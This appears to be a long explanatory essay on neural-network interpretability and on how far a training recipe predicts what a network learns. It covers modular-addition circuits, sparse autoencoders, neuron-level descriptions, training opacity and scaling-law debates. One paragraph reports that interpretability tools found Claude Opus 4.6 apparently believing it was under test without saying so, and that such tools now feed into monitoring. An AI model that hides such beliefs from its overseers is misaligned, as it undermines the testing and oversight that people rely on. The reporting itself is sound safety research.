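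Lillicrap and Kording base the link between understanding and compactness on experience, not proof. They say compactness has been necessary "so far", and they allow that people or other intelligent beings might find ways to reason about systems that are not compact.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Most of the argument depends on the third premise. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, or around 10^1600 if only plausible ones count, and nobody knows a short list of rules for judging a position. Go players have long tried to write such rules in instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, which means that the rules a list leaves out still matter a great deal, however many of the most important ones it includes.

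The number of possible games is little evidence, however, that good play has no short description. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger, but one short rule still gives perfect play. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, moves so that every column has an even number of ones. A short program could also play Go perfectly by searching every continuation, as with chess, though in practice it would never finish. Lillicrap and Kording's claim is about judging a position without a search. The difficulty of finding rules for this is evidence for their claim, but people may just not have found the right ones.

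Balloons are a better example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so no rule can replace the list. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know something about each. The measurements of isolated facts in language models support this part of the premise, since newer models store obscure facts no better than older models of the same size.

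A network that has learned a skill may not have a short description. Lillicrap and Kording point out that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 weights, and that even the compressed versions were unreadable. But this shows only the limits of the available methods, so a shorter description may still exist.

They also say they would change their minds if someone found an "intermediate language" for trained networks, in which programmers could write a powerful image classifier or Go player without training it.

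### Exact accounts, summaries and lists of parts

A "short description" could mean at least three things. An *exact account* gives the whole computation, so it could replace the network and give the same results. A *lossy summary* leaves out most of the detail but still predicts something useful. A *readable list of parts* may be very long, but a person can understand each entry.

Lillicrap and Kording discuss lossy summaries by analogy with a gas, whose temperature and pressure are enough for many accurate predictions even though nobody can track every atom. This works because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, which is not true of the cells in a brain or the weights in a trained network. They accept that a summary could help to predict something like eye movements, but they claim that no compact summary could itself do a complicated task such as recognising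 objects.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues hoped for something closer to a list of parts. They asked what would happen if researchers were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Such a list would not be compact, so it would challenge the idea that understanding requires a short description, rather than the claim about complicated worlds.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

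Nanda, Chan and colleagues give the most complete explanation of a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is one full turn plus 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It has about 227,000 weights, going by its dimensions.

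The network turns numbers into positions on circles and adds the angles. On a circle with frequency k, the number n sits n × k/113 of a turn from the starting point. It uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, it adds 100 and 50 as follows.

1. 100 × 14 is 1,400, which is 12 × 113 plus 44. The number 100 therefore sits 44/113 of a turn around the circle, at about 140.2 degrees. The embedding, a table that turns each input into activations, supplies the cosine and sine of this angle, −0.768 and 0.640.
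2. 50 × 14 is 700, which is 6 × 113 plus 22. This puts 50 at about 70.1 degrees, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940.
3. The attention step and the block after it combine these numbers using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result is about −0.864. A similar identity gives the sine, −0.504. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees, or 66/113 of a turn.
4. The output layer gives every possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and this position. Since 37 × 14 is 4 × 113 plus 66, the number 37 sits at exactly the same place and scores 1.
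5. On this circle, 45 is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. On other circles it is much further away. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

The whole computation fits on one line:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the inputs, k runs over the five frequencies, and αₖ is the weight that the network gives to each circle.

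Nanda and colleagues found the first signs of this in the embedding, where only six of the 56 possible frequencies had significant strength. The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. They tested whether the network depends on the circles by replacing or removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
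| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the output scores with the one-line formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without those ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Replacing the network's own scores with the formula improves its performance. The formula describes the algorithm exactly, but not every weight. It leaves out the remaining 5 percent of the variation, which seems to be mostly noise that slightly harms performance.

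This shows that training can produce something simple enough to describe. The third premise could still be true, because addition on a clock is about as simple a world as tic-tac-toe. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks.

The short description also fits the network only late in its training. After about 1,400 passes through the data, the network had memorised the training sums but still failed on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circles gradually formed while its answers changed little. It then quickly learned to solve new sums, a delayed jump known as *grokking*. Meanwhile, *weight decay*, a setting that pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. The recipe was the same at every stage, so someone who knew only the recipe could not tell whether the network contained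 a table of answers or an algorithm.

### Looking in the wrong coordinates

Multiplication on the same kind of clock was harder to explain. Earlier researchers found that the network seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to their use of the ordinary Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into regular waves. This transform suits addition because adding 1 always moves a number the same distance around the circle, but multiplication requires putting the numbers in a different order.

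On a clock with seven hours, for example, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents. This gives 3⁵, which is 5, and 12 is indeed 5 on this clock. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way, and its embedding also needs only a few frequencies when the numbers are arranged by exponent, called the *discrete logarithm*.

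The description was short, but it looked long in the wrong coordinates. Failed attempts at compression therefore don't prove that no short description exists. A description of one network also may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changes in architecture and training settings led to different numbers of frequencies and apparently different circuits, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of a set of objects, where matrices replace rotations.

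### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

InceptionV1 processes photographs, so it is a fairer test of the third premise. Its curve detectors get their input from simpler units that respond to lines and edges. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the layers combine these responses to detect curves, then used the main ideas to build a replacement by hand. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, without training or copying the original values.

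The handmade detectors responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the originals across a range of radii and angles. They were less robust to differences in colour and texture, which the originals handle in photographs. The replacement is therefore a lossy summary of the original detectors, but an unusually good one because it can perform part of their function.

This is a small working example of the intermediate language that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind, because somebody understood a learned computation well enough to program it directly. But it covers only one family of features, and curves are among the simpler things the network recognises. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the same series, explains that the researchers chose curves partly because they are only slightly more complex than edges and artificial curves are easy to generate.

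The article takes about 7,000 words to describe ten neurons. At that rate, describing the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 would take about 740,000 words. The actual total should be lower because related units share much of their explanation, but units that detect dog heads or car windows may need longer explanations than units that detect curves.

### Millions of features in language models

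A large language model has too many units for anyone to write an article about each one. Researchers also thought for several years that units were the wrong parts to describe, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. They turned to *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that break a model's activations down into features spread across many units.

The autoencoder takes the activations x at one point in the model and turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths f, almost all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from the few features that are active:

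f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, b, D and d are weights that the autoencoder learns. Each column of D is the direction that represents one feature. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where the first term penalises error in the reconstruction x̂, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance. People or other models then label each feature from the text that activates it.

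In 2024 Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, but about two thirds of them were never active in a large sample of text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that interpretability research aims for something like a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but he estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

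Each entry in a list like this is readable, but the list is long. At ten words per label, 34 million labels would take 340 million words. The numbers behind the labels take up even more space. Even if each activation vector had only 1,000 numbers, the feature directions alone would contain 34 billion. The whole list describes activity at only one point in the model.

Despite its size, the list leaves a lot out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) considers what happens when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations and the model continues from there. An exact reconstruction would leave the model's output unchanged. Bushnaq estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually became only as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing activations at several layers could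 do further damage. Papers tended to report the rise in loss on an ordinary scale, which hides how serious the damage is, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is difficult to do well, but broadly accepted the point.

Readable labels can also be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. The usual analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for chance. The paper cites reports that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A label therefore needs a further test,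 such as whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the label implies.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answers, which a list of features does not explain. Their *attribution graphs* trace how features influence one another for a single prompt. To build the graphs, they first trained a replacement for parts of the model, made of 30 million features of a similar kind. For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and then removed the weakest connections.

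In one case, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model first worked out the state, rather than simply recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

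Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The share of the computation they understood is smaller, because even the successful attribution graphs captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph also summarizes only one answer, and nobody has shown how to combine the graphs into a short account of the whole model.

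### Anthropic's change of priorities

The two best-known teams in the field have since moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced that the team's main focus had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey, the first author of the Haiku study, wrote that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of models and now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

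Complete explanations had proved difficult to produce, but there were other reasons for the change. Recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to check on them. Companies also need to investigate cases in which models have misbehaved, and a partial explanation today is more useful for that than a complete one in ten years. The change is therefore only modest evidence for Lillicrap and Kording's view, since a team could make it while still believing that a complete explanation exists.

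Translating a model's activity into ordinary language has worked better than expected. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The training does not directly reward readable or true descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on.

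In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. They backed up these findings with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

These translations are lossy summaries of a model's activity at one moment, not of everything stored in its weights. A translated thought about balloons does not list what the model knows about balloons. The translations are also short only because the reader already knows so much. The copy that rebuilds the activations is a whole language model, and a person who reads "balloon" fills in the rubber, the clowns and the song from memory. A description that had to teach all of this to someone who had never come across a balloon would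 be far longer.

### The case for readable neurons

Other researchers became more optimistic in the same year. Nick Cammarata, who also worked on the curve detectors, now thinks that the field abandoned individual neurons too early. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that many of the neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things in InceptionV1 resulted from ordinary flaws in its architecture, and that weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. With architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons, and with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original version.

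Cammarata also rejects his and Olah's earlier explanation of why a car unit in InceptionV1 feeds into several dog units. They had thought that this arrangement saved space and that later layers could recover the information about cars from the dog units, but Cammarata found no later unit that does so. In his view, neurons usually acquire extra roles by starting to respond to related things, and the result looks arbitrary only to someone who has not seen how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

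In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neurons had one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still matter. Even so, the share of neurons explained is far higher than in 2023, when a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent.

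At Goodfire, where Cammarata works, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used AI agents to study neurons in another Qwen model and write short descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. The team also switched neurons off and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such substitution could repair.

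Random text is an easy comparison, like the extreme photographs in Borowski and colleagues' experiment with people. The substitution test is more demanding because the description has to reproduce some of the neuron's effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the model's main neuron layers raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. This suggests a description can leave out most weak activations, but, as Bushnaq warned, a small rise in an already low loss can represent a lot of training.

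Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. For example, one neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

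Facts are still spread out even in this more orderly picture. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to it. Readable neurons are useful for some tasks even if nobody understands the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as a classifier trained for the purpose.

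The result is a readable list of parts. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind. With ten words for each neuron's strong positive activations and ten for its strong negative ones, the list would be about 33 million words, or 200 megabytes, roughly the size of a large encyclopedia. At one bit per weight, the model's learned content would be about 4 gigabytes, so the list would probably leave most of it out. It would also contain little about the connections, which a programmer would need to rebuild the model.

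The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire results but compares them with the field's original aims, which included explaining unexpected behaviour and anticipating problems. A description based on the text that usually activates a neuron may fail in unusual situations, which is when people most need an explanation.

Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that facts about balloons have no short description, but the optimists do not need one. They argue that understanding can be more like using an encyclopedia than like knowing three rules for tic-tac-toe. A reader can look up an entry, follow its references and check whether it is true without keeping the whole encyclopedia in mind. Neuron descriptions already allow some of this, although many of the links between them are still missing.

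## How far the learning rule predicts what is learned

Lillicrap and Kording advise people who want to understand a network to study its training recipe, because the recipe is short and people understand it. They conflate understanding the recipe with understanding what the network learns from it. Someone can know how to work out any step of gradient descent by hand without knowing what a network will have learned after a million steps.

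Training a system on the data always shows what it learns, but a useful prediction has to come earlier, or at least take less computation than the training.

### Opaque despite full access

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity in neural networks. *Prediction opacity* means not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network relies on. *Learning opacity* means not understanding how the weights change during training, or why training shows the large-scale behaviour it does. Lack of access can't be the cause of learning opacity, because it persists even though engineers can read every line of the training program and record every weight at every step.

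Stein and Raidl argue that training is a complex dynamical system, like the weather or an ecosystem. The weights are the system's state, the learning rule determines how that state changes, and the training data are the environment. They argue that training shares three properties with complex systems in nature, each of which makes training harder to understand.

One limit on prediction is sensitivity to starting conditions. Population biologists use the formula x → 4x(1 − x) to model how one generation's size affects the next. Ten rounds of the formula turn 0.51 into 0.530 and 0.52 into 0.996. Stein and Raidl find that neural networks are less sensitive to the exact starting weights than to the distribution from which the program draws them. They cite a 2010 study by Glorot and Bengio, in which changing the range of that distribution shifted the error on test data by up to 12 percentage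 points. In a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, a similar change determined whether a network learned at all.

Simple arithmetic explains the case in He et al., so it is a weaker example of opacity than it looks. The units in that network output zero whenever their input is negative, which removes about half of the signal's strength (its mean square) at every layer and leaves only about a billionth after 30 layers. Doubling the variance of the starting weights makes up for the loss at each layer. This rule is one of the principled guidelines for choosing starting weights, of which Stein and Raidl say there are very few.

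The second property is feedback, which the chain of two weights from the beginning of this reference illustrates. The input is 2, the weights are 0.5 and 1, and the target is 3. With a step size of 0.1, changing only the first weight would raise the output from 1 to 2.6, and changing only the second would raise it to 1.4. Gradient descent changes both at once, which raises the output to 3.64, past the target. Each weight's gradient depends on the other weight, so changing one makes the step computed for the other wrong. In a large network, each weight's step may depend on all the other weights, and it changes the conditions for every later step.

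Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be why nobody has a useful formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of biased designs, vague concepts and results that other teams can't reproduce. Some things are still predictable despite feedback. In Stein and Raidl's example of predators and prey, nobody can predict a single hunt, but a pair of equations describes how the two populations rise and fall. They think that choosing similarly coarse quantities might help with neural networks.

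The last property is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. How well it did on new shapes depended on whether it was first trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and on when it switched to the harder shapes. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image in a way people could not see, and the trained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to have this effect by calculating how training images influence predictions, so the effect was predictable, but an accidental change of the same size would rarely do as much.

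Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, since removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. Their argument makes it plausible that nobody can foresee the exact path of the weights, but different paths can lead to the same behaviour. With small steps, the two weights in the chain go from 0.5 and 1 to about 1.08 and 1.39. Swapping their starting values swaps their final values. Both networks multiply their input by 1.5, so their outputs are always the same. Experiments that keep the recipe fixed and change only the seed could test whether larger networks also end up behaving alike.

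### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran such an experiment with the language model BERT. They trained 100 copies of the pretrained model to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier added to each.

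On new examples of the usual kind, any two copies agreed on an average of 93.1 percent of the answers. On 72 percent of the examples, the 100 copies were either all correct or all incorrect.

McCoy and colleagues then tested for the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. The shortcut often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

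| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the usual kind | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Same words rearranged, meaning not implied | 5% | 55% |
| Only examples with subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 66.2% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the rearranged sentences, so the worst copies were almost always following the lazy rule. The copies were fairly consistent in the other five categories of this test. They diverged where the training examples did little to distinguish the lazy rule from a proper reading of the sentence, since both gave the same answer in most of them. McCoy and colleagues think that the loss has many low points that a network with few built-in biases is equally likely to reach. If so, a recipe with stronger biases should produce more uniform copies.

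*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 copies. The copies that handled the rearranged sentences relatively well and those that failed lay in separate *basins*, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Further ordinary training would therefore be unlikely to turn one kind of copy into the other.

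Small differences between seeds are weaker evidence of a real difference. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21, so most of the apparent difference between its copies came from the particular questions in the test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the difference was real. Luck with the questions cannot explain McCoy's results either, because even on a test with only 100 questions it would rarely move a score by more than 15 points.

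BERT is very small by current standards, and McCoy's copies all had the same pretraining. Training a leading language model a hundred times from scratch to see how the copies differ would be too expensive.

### Two algorithms for the same sums

Networks that get every answer right can also differ in how they do it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. One, a standard transformer, used the method that Nanda and colleagues found, which places numbers on circles and adds their angles. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention step so that it could not respond to the input. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but then used a different method, which they named the Pizza.

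The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, the halfway point between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, as does the halfway point between 2 and 6. For 10 and 10, it lies at 10, directly opposite 4. All three pairs add up to 8 on this clock, and their halfway points lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest the point, which amounts to finding which slices of a pizza the point falls in.

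The method cannot tell different answers apart when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, where all the lines meet, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the answer is different. A Pizza network's confidence should therefore fall as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, while a Clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance.

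Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the methods. On each of the second network's main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. The network solved 32.8 percent of the sums with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

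These two networks have slightly different recipes, so this is a looser test than McCoy's. When Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and attention strength, networks switched sharply between the two methods. Some ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures without circles. Changing the starting weights could also change the method.

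The switch makes sense in hindsight. The Clock has to multiply numbers from the two inputs, which attention makes easy. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which ordinary units can compute. Someone who knew both methods could have guessed from the architecture which was more likely, but nobody had described the Pizza until Zhong and colleagues looked inside a network that used it.

### What separately trained networks share

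The Pizza and Clock methods may be less different than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reanalyzes Zhong's Pizza network. One group of its neurons has a frequency of 15 and responds to roughly every fourth number, since 59 divided by 15 is about 3.9. Other groups respond at other intervals, and together the groups single out one answer, as they do in Clock networks.

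This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 5 is the only whole number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. The networks use an approximate version because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to use as divisors. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes.

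*A Toy Model of Universality* found a similar mixture in networks that learn other operations. Its analysis could describe the whole family of circuits that the networks draw on, but each network learned an arbitrary selection of them in an arbitrary order. In image networks, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several architectures besides InceptionV1. They regarded this evidence as anecdotal because it covers only a few simple features.

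Such findings show that some learned content is predictable. Anyone who trains a new image network on photographs can reasonably expect curve detectors, but that prediction comes from experience with earlier networks. If different architectures trained on similar photographs develop the same features, the photographs and the task probably explain more than the details of the recipe do. McCoy's results also fit this explanation, since the copies agreed where the examples determined the answer.

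Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the effects of recipes and data more directly. They trained small language models on combinations of typical public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for the same test results by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7, so someone who knew only the recipe would have missed the larger part of the improvement. However, the models were small, the tests were fairly easy and the results were noisy. The experiment also measured how efficiently the models learned, not which features they had.

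### Predicting the loss

The loss is much easier to predict than the features. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then studying language models at OpenAI, found that the loss on new text falls as a power law in computation, data and the number of weights, a result that the podcast CoRecursive still uses to explain why larger models worked. A common form of this *scaling law*, from work at DeepMind by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is

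L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the average loss per token on new text.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and α describe how quickly the loss falls with more weights, and B and β how quickly it falls with more data.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With these values, a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much data, which takes about a hundred times the computation, the loss should be 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13.

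Such forecasts let companies plan expensive training runs. Researchers find the five constants by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses, rather than by calculating them from the learning rule. They then extend the curve. A different training recipe or collection of text can change the constants. Like the equations for predators and prey, the law describes a coarse quantity well, but it does not describe the individual weights.

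### The 2026 exchange on loss and ability

In November 2026, it became a practical question how much a predicted loss reveals about a model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness abilities that come from one simple process, training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large collection of data. Pachocki proposed *perplexity* as a measure that AI companies could share when they agree on safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, which was about eleven for microgpt.

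OpenAI published the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of its models since GPT-3.5 on unseen code from the company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analyses 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

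A scaling law with fixed constants does not predict this. If N and D grow by the same factor every year, the last two terms of the formula shrink by a fixed percentage, so each year's fall is smaller than the one before, and something else must have changed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is a guess from public information, and gw offers it only as the explanation to use until someone finds a better one. If gw is right, only someone who knew what OpenAI was about to change could have predicted the loss.

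The acceleration could also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, calls it possible but doubtful, and adds that OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen data. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which could make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that this mattered little for 19 openly available reasoning models, whose perplexities on code, web text and other material were closely correlated.

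Loss predicts ability less reliably. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss has been measured.

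Capability and loss have also changed pace at different times. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four capability measures after 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's loss fell slowly for most of that time. In 2026 it began falling faster, but two broad capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an unconfirmed hypothesis from METR researchers that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

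Ivanov estimated the size of the gap. Among the 19 models, the expected capability score at the same perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about half (plausibly 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Perplexity and release date together predicted the scores well, so the loss is informative, but it leaves out a great deal. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models.

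Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who also co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest. A measurement taken before this stage can't reveal the dispositions it produces.

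Even without a later stage, we could not tell a model's skills from its loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose arithmetic makes up 1 percent of a test text, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5. The model has become good at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.025, about as much as OpenAI's models improved in a typical year before 2026. A slight improvement in punctuation and common phrases could lower the average by the same amount. Ivanov gives an extreme case in the other direction, a model that has infinite perplexity because it never outputs the letter Z but could still be extremely capable.

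For the same reason, a scaling law could have predicted many of the losses on OpenAI's chart without predicting what each model would be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Companies can look for links between loss and ability afterwards and extend them to the next model, but they have to know which ability to test for.

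### What theory can derive from a recipe

For very small networks, theory can go beyond fitting a curve and predict the final weights without running the training. In the chain of two weights, each weight's gradient is the other weight times a common factor. With small steps, the squares of the two weights therefore change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its starting value of 1² − 0.5² = 0.75. The loss reaches zero when the product of the weights is 1.5. The only positive numbers that meet both conditions are about 1.08 and 1.39, so training ends there.

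In large networks, researchers can derive some conditions for successful learning from theory, such as He's rule for starting weights and a limit on the step size. In the network with one weight, the gradient changes by 8 for every unit change in the weight, and gradient descent settles only if the step size is below 2/8, or 0.25, which is why a step size of 0.1 worked and 0.3 did not. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that larger networks often train at this limit. The curvature of the loss rises until the steps are almost too large, then stays near that point while the loss fluctuates but falls in the long run.

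Stein and Raidl list this behaviour among several that surprised researchers, along with grokking and networks that fit noisy training data perfectly yet still do well on new data. Theorists have since made progress with some of them. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues derived equations that follow the average path of the weights through the oscillations. But solving these equations requires the gradients of the particular network on its own data, which amounts to another way of running the training. The solution is a list of weights, and researchers must still work out what those weights do.

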